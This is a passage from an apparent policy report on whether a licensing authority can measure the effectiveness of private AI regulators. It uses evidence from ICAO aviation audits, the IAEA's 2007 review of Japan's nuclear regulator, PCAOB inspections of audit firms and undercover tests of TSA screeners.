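The coefficient b describes how expected deaths change with compliance when GDP and population stay the same. For illustration, if b were −0.02 per percentage point, a country that scored ten points higher would have about 18% fewer expected deaths. A licensing authority would want to know the size of b and its margin of error, because a statistically significant effect can be too small to matter for a licence.

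Adjusting for GDP accounts for the possibility that rich countries can afford both better regulators and better aircraft, but not for differences in how well governments work. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) finds that countries whose governments are more effective overall also have higher ICAO scores. An effective government might build better airports and train better air traffic controllers as well as pass more audit questions, so its flights could be safer even if its aviation inspectors added little to safety.

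*Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) studied airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and found better safety records among those based in countries with stricter legal regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure. These advantages often occur together, so it is hard to attribute the better records to any one of them. *Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) found that fatality records for 2008 to 2012 were improving in the countries that had advanced furthest in their development but not in the least developed ones. Better regulation may be part of the reason, but so may the other changes that come with development.

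The link between audit scores and safety is therefore plausible and has some statistical support, which is more than the incident rates of US airlines had. But a link across countries does not establish that a regulator's score predicts later accidents, or that raising the score makes flying safer. Much of the link may come from differences between countries with hardly any oversight and those with a great deal. A licensing authority would choose among applicants that had all met its minimum requirements, so they would differ less from one another.

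As with individual airlines, accidents are too rare to test the score by comparing one good regulator with another. In 2017 there were five fatal accidents in 36.6 million scheduled commercial departures worldwide. At that rate, a country with 500,000 departures a year would expect one fatal accident about every 15 years. A country of the same size with twice the risk would still have a 26% chance of none in a decade.

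Besides scoring countries, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" when a country does not provide enough oversight to ensure that it applies ICAO's standards. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* notes that such a concern does not necessarily mean that any particular airline or airport is unsafe. These declarations are a sensible addition to the score, which averages hundreds of answers, because one serious failure can be dangerous even if it barely changes the average.

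### Actual and projected accidents

For the programme's 25th anniversary, ICAO published a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. One line shows actual accidents, which declined. The other shows how many there would have been if the accident rate had stayed at the lowest level reached between 1975 and 1999 while traffic grew. The gap between the lines is meant to illustrate how much safer flying has become since the audits began in 1999.

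Using the lowest earlier rate instead of the average makes the improvement look smaller. But the projection assumes that without the audits and everything else that changed, the rate would have stopped falling. Flying was already becoming safer before 1999, as the earlier fall in passengers' risk of death on major US airlines shows.

Suppose the fatal accident rate had been falling by 5% a year before 1999 and kept falling at the same pace. By 2024 it would have been 72% lower, and a projection at the 1999 rate would show 3.6 times as many accidents as actually happened. The chart would show a large gap between projected and actual accidents even if the audits had made no difference.

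ICAO itself credits the improvement to the audits together with better technology and other safety measures, and the chart does not show how much each contributed. ICAO has audited 187 of its 193 members, so there is no obvious comparison group of unaudited countries. But it audited them at different times, which might help to isolate the audits' effect.

Short-term changes are no more conclusive. According to ICAO's *Safety Report* (2018), the average audit score rose from 64.7% to 65.5% in 2017. The accident rate also rose, from 2.1 to 2.4 per million departures, but deaths fell from 182 to 50. Someone could cite these figures to argue either that better oversight saves lives or that it doesn't prevent accidents. The number of accidents rose from 75 to 88, which could easily be chance, and a single crash could have reversed the fall in deaths.

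ICAO set a target for every country to score at least 60% by the end of 2017, and about 69% of countries reached it. Such a target gives governments something to act on, unlike a target for crashes, which most countries will not have anyway. It can also encourage a country at 58% to address the few audit questions that are easiest to fix.

### Targets and alert levels

ICAO also wants regulators to monitor safety between audits. Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on which ICAO's standards are based, covers safety management. Under it, countries and airlines monitor safety performance indicators, such as how often aircraft enter a runway without permission. An indicator can have a target, which is the improvement the regulator hopes for, and an alert level, which indicates that something may have gone wrong.

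ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* explains how to set alert levels from the mean and standard deviation of past data. Suppose an airport recorded these monthly rates of runway incidents per 10,000 flights last year:

4, 6, 5, 7, 5, 3, 6, 4, 5, 6, 4, 5

The mean is 5.0 and the standard deviation is about 1.08. If the regulator wants a 5% improvement, the target for this year's average is 4.75. The alert levels are one, two and three standard deviations above last year's mean:

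| Level | Incidents per 10,000 flights | When it triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 6.1 | Three months in a row above it |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 7.2 | Two months in a row above it |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 8.2 | One month above it |

If the next three months have rates of 6.5, 6.3 and 6.4, the regulator gets an alert. None of these months is worse than last year's worst month, but three rates this high in a row are unlikely to be chance. The method therefore detects a moderate, lasting increase that someone looking only for a single very bad month would miss.

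Many countries don't have the data for this. ICAO reports that 55% of countries have not yet set up an accident and incident database that supports effective analysis, and only 38% have a process to ensure that serious incidents are investigated properly.

Even when nothing has changed, these rules produce a false alert for a given indicator in roughly one year out of twenty, assuming monthly rates follow a normal distribution. A regulator that tracks 20 independent indicators would then get at least one false alert in about two years out of three. The true figure would probably be higher, because twelve months are too few to estimate the standard deviation accurately. An alert is a good reason to investigate, but not to punish anyone before the investigation.

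The method compares each organisation with its own past, which is a more serious problem for licensing. Suppose one private AI regulator's clients average 5 serious incidents a month and another's average 20, with similar clients and reporting. If both rates stay steady, neither regulator will get many alerts, although one has four times the incidents. The regulator with the worse record also has an easier baseline to beat. And if the authority recalculates the levels every year, a regulator whose incidents rise by 10% a year may avoid an alert in most years, even though its rate will double in just over seven years. The authority could prevent both problems by keeping the original baseline and adding a fixed limit that applies to every regulator.

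Alert levels work only for events that happen often enough to have a meaningful average. If a type of catastrophe has never happened, the mean and standard deviation of its recorded rate are both zero, so there is no alert until the first one happens.

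## Can other regulators judge whether a nuclear regulator is effective?

Nuclear regulators review one another through the Integrated Regulatory Review Service. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that writes nuclear safety standards, has run it since 2006. The reviewers, mostly senior officials from other countries' regulators, write a report with advice instead of calculating a percentage score as ICAO's auditors do. One team reviewed Japan's regulator in June 2007, less than four years before the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. We can therefore check whether the team noticed the weaknesses that investigators later blamed for the accident.

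### How a review works

A government has to ask for a review, and it chooses which parts of its system the team will examine. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the main steps:

1. The regulator answers a questionnaire and assesses itself against the IAEA's standards.
2. A small team checks the self-assessment and picks issues for the main visit. In Japan, five people spent four days on this.
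3. The full team reads documents, interviews officials and watches an inspection. Japan's team had ten experts from nine countries, plus IAEA staff, and spent six days there.
4. The team gives the regulator a draft, considers its comments and writes the final report.

The country can later invite a follow-up mission to see what it has done about the advice. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* describes a seven-day follow-up mission that checked progress on 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions from October 2019.

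The standards are fairly general. For example, a regulator must be "effectively independent" of organisations that promote nuclear power and must have the authority to inspect a plant at any time. According to the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, reviewers make a recommendation when something important that the standards require is missing, incomplete or badly implemented. A suggestion is a milder proposal for improvement, and a good practice is one that other countries might copy.

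### Why is there no score?

The IAEA calls the service "neither an inspection nor an audit" and intends it to help regulators learn from one another. Its reviewers accept that countries can organise regulation in different ways. The Japan report warns against judging the regulator by the number of findings or comparing that number with other countries' numbers, and the IAEA (2024) repeated the warning in its report on the UK follow-up.

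The warning is justified because reviews differ in scope. Japan had asked for its 2007 review to cover only nuclear power plants, while the UK's 2019 review covered 15 regulatory bodies, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Japan received ten recommendations, so a count would make its regulator look more than twice as good as the UK's. Like ICAO's overall score, a count would also give a missing staffing plan the same weight as missing rules on severe accidents.

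### Indicators of a regulator's performance

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has looked for more measurable evidence. NEA's *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2009) reprints guidance by senior regulators, who agreed that a regulator with enough authority and resources is effective when it:

- ensures that operators maintain an acceptable level of safety
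- develops and maintains its own competence
- acts to prevent safety from getting worse and to promote improvements
- works promptly, at reasonable cost and in a way that gives operators, the public and the government confidence
- keeps trying to improve its performance

Operators' confidence is a risky criterion for judging a private regulator. Its clients may have confidence in it because it is competent and consistent, or because it rarely asks them to do anything expensive.

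The NEA's experts distinguish effectiveness, doing "the right work", from efficiency, doing "the work right". A regulator that completes every planned inspection on time and within budget is efficient, but it is ineffective if the plan leaves out the most dangerous equipment, as the NRC's baseline inspections left out the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse.

The NEA's experts also distinguish direct indicators from indirect ones. Direct indicators measure the regulator's own work, such as whether it meets deadlines and its internal standards for reports. They are easier to interpret but provide little information about safety. Indirect indicators measure the plants, through figures much like those in the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process. These are more closely related to safety but depend mainly on the operators, and the experts thought it "very difficult, if not impossible" to work out the regulator's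 effect on any single figure.

They did propose a way to estimate part of a regulator's contribution to safety. Operators submit risk assessments that have already passed their own internal checks, and the regulator often persuades them to reduce the risk further. Suppose an operator proposes a design with a 20 in a million annual chance of a severe accident, and the regulator accepts it only after changes that reduce the chance to 12 in a million. The regulator's contribution would be the reduction of 8 in a million per year.

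The NEA's experts warned that this measure could discourage a regulator from accepting a design that was already safe enough. It would be even easier to abuse in a market. An operator that had always planned to build the safer design could submit a less safe one first and then agree to change it, so that a friendly regulator would get credit for an improvement it had not caused.

Regulators from nine countries tested direct indicators for a year. According to NEA, the indicators covered competence, promoting safety, continuous improvement, internal processes and stakeholder confidence. The group that ran the pilot found them useful for assessing and explaining a regulator's work. But the pilot measured only what regulators did, so it could not show whether regulators with better results made plants safer.

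A similar trial among European environmental inspectorates was more discouraging. IMPEL's *Developing performance indicators for environmental inspection systems* reports that the results were often hard to compare between countries. Participants agreed that the indicators gave only a partial picture of an inspectorate's capacity and did not show how effective it was.

### What the reviewers found in Japan

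Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was attached to the energy agency within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministry and the energy agency also promoted nuclear power, and the minister signed reactor licences. The 2007 team nevertheless concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. It noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promoting nuclear power.

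The team found several other weaknesses:

- The law let inspectors carry out inspections only at set times. In some cases, access for continual inspection depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator.
- NISA had a clear legal basis for closing a plant with faulty equipment, but not one whose operator performed badly.
- Incidents abroad had usually not led to action until something similar happened in Japan.
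- Japan had no legal rules on accidents more severe than those a plant's designers had planned for. Operators prepared for them voluntarily, at the government's request.

The team made recommendations on the first three. On severe accidents it made only a suggestion, that NISA should "continue to develop" its approach. The report's summary lists five priorities, including staffing, human error and relations with industry. None concerns the four weaknesses above or NISA's independence from the ministry.

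### What investigators concluded after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power that the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant needed to cool its reactors, and three of them melted down. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed an independent commission, which investigated for about six months. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "profoundly manmade" and wrote that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it.

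The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner, in a passage that beSpacific's *Report* quotes. It considered the organisational and regulatory systems more important than any individual's incompetence. According to BBC's *Fukushima report*, it also found "gaping holes" in safety standards and emergency procedures. The 2007 team had noticed some of these problems but not others:

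| Criticism after the accident | What the 2007 team had concluded |
|---|---|
| The bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power also regulated it | NISA was effectively independent |
| Regulators colluded with TEPCO | NISA should build more trust with operators |
| The industry did not learn from accidents abroad | NISA should make sure that operators learn from foreign plants |
| Operators covered up small accidents | NISA should define more clearly which minor events operators must report |
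| Safety standards had large gaps | NISA should continue its work on severe accidents |

The team and the commission differed most sharply on NISA's relations with the industry. The team had the impression that NISA tended to overrule operators instead of listening to them, and it praised the agency's "relationship management" programme as best practice. The team and the commission may both have been right, since a regulator can be overbearing about small technical details and still avoid demanding expensive changes. But the team learned about the relationship mostly from NISA and the industry, which had little reason to describe it as collusion.

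The team also had evidence that should have made it more suspicious. It knew that TEPCO had falsified data and that operators had planned cover-ups. It also knew that some NISA officials spent their careers moving between NISA and other departments of the ministry. The report treats these moves as a temporary loss of expertise, not as a reason for officials to avoid upsetting the people they might work for next.

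The table overstates how well the reviewers did, because a broad report with 28 recommendations and suggestions will probably contain something relevant to almost any later accident. None of the 28 concerns tsunamis. However, the reviewers had six days and visited one plant, which was not Fukushima Daiichi, while the commission had six months and knew what had gone wrong. Some of the commission's explanations are also hard to test, such as Kurokawa's claim that the fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture.

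### Would the power to enforce the advice have helped?

Defenders of the mission can point out that it gave Japan relevant advice and had no power to make anyone follow it. Under the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), each country remains responsible for its own safety. NISA also could not have acted on all of the advice by itself. For instance, the law set the times for inspections, so only legislators could change them. Nicic (2016), in *The Role of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*, lists as a general challenge that regulators struggle to act on advice that reviewers address to their governments.

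This is a good defence of the recommendations on inspections and foreign accidents. If Japan had thoroughly followed the one on foreign accidents, its plants might have been better prepared. The defence does not excuse the finding on independence, because the team had told Japan that its arrangements met the standard. On severe accidents, the team had asked for so little that NISA could have complied without requiring operators to change anything.

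A licensing authority could make a private regulator act on reviewers' advice by threatening to withdraw its licence, but the advice would need to be more precise than what Japan received. Six of the 28 recommendations and suggestions for Japan were to "continue" existing work, and it would be hard to justify revoking a licence over advice that vague.

### Could a licence depend on peer review?

The great strength of peer review is that experienced regulators can notice problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist. Counting inspections would not have revealed that access to a plant depended on a gentlemen's agreement. Reviewers can also ask why a regulator made a decision, which matters when the right decision depends on technical judgement.

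Courtesy is a weakness of these reviews, though. The report on Japan credits NISA with 17 good practices, including being "extremely proactive" in seeking to set up a quality management system, even though the reviewers thought much of the work remained. Reviewers have reasons to be polite, because they may want a productive relationship with their hosts and their own agencies may be reviewed next. Politeness matters little if the purpose is to learn, but a licensing authority needs to know whether a system works.

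Reviews are also infrequent. The UK's 2019 review was its fourth since 2006 but the first to cover its whole system, and the follow-up came about four years later. A regulator with a three-year designation, as in the early draft of California's SB 813, would have had to renew it before the follow-up.

The authority could fix some of these problems by making reviews compulsory, choosing the reviewers and deciding what they examine. But the regulator might then assess itself less honestly, because it could lose its licence over the evidence it provides.

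Sending two separate teams, which would reveal the noise in audit scores, could also help the authority estimate how much reviewers miss. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, including ten that the first team also found. The second team has then found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it found about half of all the weaknesses, the total is about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

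The two teams found 25 different weaknesses between them, so about five remain. But this estimate assumes that the teams' findings are independent. Reviewers with similar careers who use the same standards will tend to overlook the same things, and the estimate will be too low. For example, two teams that both accepted that NISA was independent would have agreed with each other and missed the problem.

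### What if the reviewers are competitors?

National nuclear regulators don't compete for plants, so an American reviewer gains nothing if Japan's regulator gets a bad report. Private AI regulators would compete for the same developers, so a reviewer from one would have a financial reason to exaggerate another's faults. If five regulators had equal shares of the market and one lost its licence, each of the others could expect about a quarter more business.

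A few regulators that regularly review one another could instead all go easy on their rivals and expect the same in return. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a report was mild because the regulator had done good work or because the reviewer was being lenient. Reviewers would also see their rivals' methods, and a regulator that had invented a better test for dangerous models might not want to share it.

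The authority could instead recruit reviewers from foreign regulators, universities and its own staff, although many people with the right expertise would probably have worked for a regulator or developer in the same market. Rivals could still provide evidence, and Hadfield and Clark expect competitors to expose cheats. The authority can check a specific claim, for example that a regulator approved a model despite a known fault, even if the rival making it stands to gain, but it should not let that rival decide the case.

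## What do inspection deficiency rates reveal about audit firms?

Audit firms are probably the closest existing parallel to private AI regulators. A firm must register with a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), before it can audit companies listed in the US. Those companies pay the firm's fees, and the PCAOB inspects the firm's work. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises it. The PCAOB sets the auditing standards, whereas under the AI proposals private regulators would write their own requirements.

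The nuclear reviewers who visited Japan refused to score its regulator. The PCAOB, by contrast, publishes figures that let anyone calculate a deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the inspector finds that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion.

### How inspectors choose and judge audits

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that inspectors visited 171 firms in 2024 and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. Inspectors choose most audits because they expect problems, for example at regional banks with investments that are hard to value or companies that have just merged. They choose others at random so that firms cannot predict the selection.

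PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) show the mix of audits inspected at two of the "Big Four" firms that dominate the industry (the others are EY and PwC). At each firm, inspectors picked 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random. A "target team" that studies emerging problems, such as audit work sent to offshore centres, picked another four.

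Inspectors read the auditor's files and interview the staff who did the work. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in writing and the firm can respond. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report. In these cases, the inspectors believe the firm signed its opinion on the company's accounts, or on its internal controls (the checks a company uses to prevent errors and fraud), without enough evidence. At one Deloitte client, for instance, the auditors tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue. Other breaches, such as not telling the client's audit committee something it should know, go into Parts I.B and I.C.

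The deficiency rate counts only Part I.A:

deficiency rate = inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency ÷ inspected audits × 100

EY had three audits with serious deficiencies out of 64 in 2025, so its rate was 4.7%. An audit with five such deficiencies counts the same as an audit with one.

### Deficiency rates from 2020 to 2025

The rates up to 2024 come from the PCAOB staff update and from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (both 2025). The 2025 rate comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

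| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% (estimate) | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The reports that the board published in August 2026 cover only the six largest firms, so they do not give a 2025 rate for the whole industry. Ho and Flook list the results for each of the six:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
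|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

This table can't reliably rank firms as close as KPMG and Deloitte, which had eight and three deficient audits in 2025. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between two equally good firms more than one time in ten. The gap between the Big Four and the other two firms is far too large to be luck, but it could reflect differences in their clients or in which audits the inspectors chose.

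### Two equally good firms can get different rates

Suppose two firms each do 1,000 audits a year, of which 200 are difficult and 800 are routine. At both firms, 30% of the difficult audits and 5% of the routine ones are deficient. Each firm's true deficiency rate is therefore 10%. Inspectors review 60 audits at each firm, but they choose many more difficult ones from Firm A, perhaps because its clients include more banks in the news:

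| | Difficult audits inspected | Routine audits inspected | Expected deficient audits | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 48 | 12 | 14.4 + 0.6 = 15 | 25% |
| Firm B | 16 | 44 | 4.8 + 2.2 = 7 | 12% |

Firm A appears to be twice as bad. An authority could correct this if inspectors chose audits at random within each group, difficult and routine. It would calculate a deficiency rate for each group and weight it by the group's share of the firm's work, which gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% for both firms. The correction fails if inspectors pick the difficult audits that look worst.

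The board warns in the KPMG and Deloitte reports that the audits it selects are not representative and that results are not necessarily comparable between firms or years. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* makes the same point. The centre represents the audit industry, which has an interest in playing down bad results, but it is right about this.

Nor can we assume that picking risky audits always inflates the rate by the same amount. PCAOB staff found serious deficiencies in 40% of risk-based picks and 39% of random ones in 2023, so choosing for risk made almost no difference. They expected 37% and 19% for 2024. The combined results for KPMG and Deloitte changed in a similar way:

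| Inspection year | Risk-based picks with Part I.A deficiencies | Other picks with Part I.A deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 of 85 (24%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| 2024 | 21 of 96 (22%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| 2025 | 11 of 96 (11%) | 0 of 32 (0%) |

The random picks are the best evidence of a firm's average quality, but there are very few. A firm whose audits were deficient 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of a clean result on 12 random picks. The board would need about 430 random picks from each firm to have an 80% chance of telling one with a 5% deficiency rate from one with a 10% rate. That would take 36 years at 12 picks a year from each firm.

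The smallest firms are even harder to judge. In 2024, inspectors reviewed 312 audits at the six largest firms and about 490 at the other 165, or about three per firm. A firm that gets three audits in ten wrong has a 34% chance of passing all three reviews, and the board might not return for three years. The annual deficiency rate for all firms also depends on which small firms are due for inspection. Among firms that the board inspects every three years and that don't belong to a global network, about 61% of the audits inspected in 2024 were deficient, three times the Big Four's rate.

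Inspectors also vary which parts of an audit they review from year to year. At KPMG, they reviewed inventory 20 times in 2023, 12 times in 2024 and 20 times in 2025. Investment securities were involved in seven of the firm's 15 deficient audits in 2023, so reviewing them less often could by itself have lowered its deficiency rate. But that was not the main reason the rate later fell, because inspectors reviewed securities in ten audits in 2025 and found no serious deficiency in any of them.

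### Did audits improve, or did inspectors become more lenient?

The Big Four had 50 deficient audits out of 255 in 2024 and 20 out of 256 in 2025. If nothing had changed, the chance of a difference this large would be about 1 in 10,000. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, reaches a similar figure in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He suspects that the PCAOB may have changed more than the firms did.

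The overseer changed. The SEC (2026) appointed a new chairman and three other members in January, leaving only one member of the previous board, and its chairman promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors". According to Kramer, the SEC also sharply cut the board's budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially. In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board planned to close the office that represents investors.

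A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft inspection report, and the board can remove findings before publication. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Kramer notes that the board dated all four Big Four reports the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026. EY's report came last, and EY's deficiency rate had fallen the most. He thinks firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings. He also asks whether the new chairman, who spent 40 years at EY before retiring in 2019, stayed out of decisions about the firm.

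Kramer admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps challenges confidential, and there are reasons to doubt it. Thomson Reuters reported in 2025, before the new board took office, that preliminary results for that year's inspections already showed further improvement at the largest firms. Kramer finds 8% implausible partly because the trend from 2023 to 2024 would have led to 14%, but two points are a poor basis for a forecast. The Big Four's rate was 12% as recently as 2020, when Deloitte's was 4%. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved a great deal in 2025, which makes it less likely that the Big Four received special treatment, though inspectors might have become more lenient with everyone.

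EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. PCAOB staff attributed the earlier improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision. Both explanations are plausible, but each comes from an organisation that benefits from it.

Foreign results are only weakly relevant. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions, serious or minor findings had become more common in inspected audits of listed companies since 2022. The American improvement looks unusual by comparison, but those regulators inspect different firms and may be stricter or more lenient than the PCAOB.

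The board could test whether its own strictness has changed. Each year it could give inspectors some files from old inspections, with the names and findings removed, and ask them to judge the audits again. If inspectors in 2022 had found 15 of 60 files deficient and inspectors in 2025 found only five in the same files, the board would have become less strict. A licensing authority could do the same with its assessments of private AI regulators. It would need to choose files that inspectors do not recognise and apply the rules in force at the time of the original assessment.

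Even if audits did improve, inspection might not be the cause. The board was inspecting firms throughout 2020 to 2023, when the overall deficiency rate rose from 29% to 46%. Its staff associate that rise with the pandemic, and the rate might have risen further without inspections. Researchers could help settle whether inspections improve audits by comparing small firms that had just been inspected with similar firms still waiting their turn in the three-year cycle.

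### Do deficient audits lead to wrong accounts?

A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor might have missed a serious error, but the company's accounts may still be correct. After inspectors find a deficiency, the audit firm often does the missing work, which may confirm its opinion or reveal an error that forces the company to restate its accounts.

KPMG had 36 deficient audits from 2023 to 2025. The KPMG inspection report describes two cases in which the client corrected a misstatement after an inspection, both by adjusting earlier figures in a later filing. In 2025, none of the 11 deficient audits at KPMG and Deloitte fell into the board's most serious category, in which an inspection reveals that the auditor's opinion was wrong.

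More than two of the 36 sets of accounts may have contained errors. Inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not the company's books. The board's most serious category also leaves out restatements unrelated to the inspection.

To find out whether deficiencies predict wrong accounts, we would need to know how often companies restate after both deficient and clean audits. If 4% of companies restated after a deficient audit and 2% after a clean one, restatements would be twice as likely after a deficient audit. We would also have to exclude restatements that the inspection itself caused. Otherwise deficient audits would have more restatements simply because someone had gone back and checked them.

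With those invented rates, researchers would need about 1,100 audits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2024 inspections found over 300 deficient audits across the industry, so researchers could collect enough in about four years. The Big Four had only 20 in 2025, and at that pace collecting enough from them would take more than 50 years. Researchers could therefore test for a link between deficiencies and restatements across the industry, but a licensing authority could not wait for a separate test of each firm.

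### KPMG obtains the inspection lists

After doing badly in inspections, KPMG hired people who had worked at the PCAOB. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Staff revised the files for some of these audits after KPMG had issued its opinions and before the inspectors saw them. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams.

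The case is good evidence that the deficiency rate mattered to KPMG, since senior people risked their careers to improve it. It also shows how a firm can improve its rate without doing its audits much better. Suppose 30% of a firm's 1,000 audits are deficient, and the firm learns which 60 the board will inspect. If staff repair half the deficient files among those 60, the reported rate falls to 15%. The true rate across all 1,000 falls only to 29.1%, and investors have already relied on the original opinions.

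The board has since made this kind of cheating harder. It is shortening the time firms have to assemble their final files after releasing an audit report from 45 days to 14, which leaves less opportunity to alter them. Inspectors also sometimes review an audit from an earlier year, which a firm is less likely to expect.

A licensing authority should expect private AI regulators to want its inspection plans just as much. They would have even more at stake if their licences depended on the results, and both sides would probably hire from the same small group of experts. The authority could collect copies of a regulator's files before revealing which ones it will inspect.

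### From single audits to quality-control systems

The new board plans to judge firms more by their quality-control systems, meaning how they train and supervise staff, assess risks and correct mistakes. In a speech, its chairman, Logothetis, promised inspections "more acutely focused" on these systems (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026) describes staff proposals to move away from an "engagement-centered" model, in which inspectors concentrate on individual audits.

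The PCAOB adopted QC 1000, a new standard for these systems, in May 2024, then postponed its effective date by a year to December 15, 2026 (PCAOB, *All Inspections Updates*). *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (Cohn, 2026) reported in September that the board had voted to ease the standard's requirements. The SEC approved the amended version on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

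Examining a firm's quality control system can reveal why it keeps making the same mistake, which a count of deficient audits cannot. But a firm can have excellent procedures on paper and still do poor audits, just as a country can pass ICAO's questions on aviation law without inspecting its airlines. The public would also see less, because the board must by law keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In 2024 the board made decisions on 101 inspection reports and found that about a third of the firms had failed to fix at least one problem. These decisions are useful evidence because they show how a firm responded after being told about a weakness.

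The chairman also wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to help find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said the board might inspect more audits as a result. Firms know their clients better than inspectors do, so this could make the selection more accurate. But it would also give firms some influence over which audits the board examines, which they did not have in 2024. A firm might describe a troublesome client as low-risk to keep inspectors away. The board could discourage this by continuing to pick some audits at random and checking whether those the firm called low-risk really were.

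## Can planted violations show whether an overseer is paying attention?

When PCAOB inspectors read an audit file, they often can't tell whether the accounts contain an error that the auditor missed. A covert test avoids this problem. The tester plants a violation without the overseer's knowledge and sees whether the overseer detects it. Because the tester knows which violation was planted, there is little doubt about whether the overseer missed it.

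Suppose the city council secretly fits dead batteries in 20 smoke alarms before the fire inspection firm's next visits, and the firm reports 18 of them, a detection rate of 90%. The result doesn't depend on how old the buildings are or how careful the tenants are, and the council doesn't have to wait for a fire. ICAO's audits and the IAEA's peer reviews also examine regulators directly, but they mostly look at procedures, while a covert test measures whether those procedures catch violations.

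### Tests at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at US airports or supervises private companies that do. In June 2015, ABC News reported, citing unnamed officials, that Department of Homeland Security investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). Government officials also confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

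The official record supports the conclusion but does not give the number. Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, called the results "disappointing and troubling" in his testimony to Congress, *TSA*, but said the details were classified. He mentioned eight airports, whereas ABC had written of dozens. Some of the eight used private screeners, and Roth said the results were consistent everywhere, so the contractors apparently did no better than government staff.

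Three detections in 70 tests is a rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 12%. Luck cannot explain so low a rate, but unrealistically difficult tests might. In 2013 the head of the TSA had called the agency's undercover testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. The 2015 result is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because Roth's testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, and he said they had tested the checkpoints under real-world conditions.

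The department tested checkpoints again in 2017. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* repeats an ABC source's claim that screeners failed about 80% of the time. If investigators again ran 70 tests, the drop in the failure rate from 96% was probably more than luck. But the tests might have been easier, and the public cannot check because the 2017 report is classified too.

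### Self-tests and tip-offs

The TSA also tests its own screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the results of about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018, in which headquarters staff and local airport staff ran the same kinds of tests. At checkpoints, the local teams recorded higher detection rates in all three half-year periods, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit each time. For checked baggage, the two teams' results were close enough to meet the TSA's standard.

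GAO found some likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised the test bag. The TSA still used the local detection rates as a performance measure in its reports to the White House budget office.

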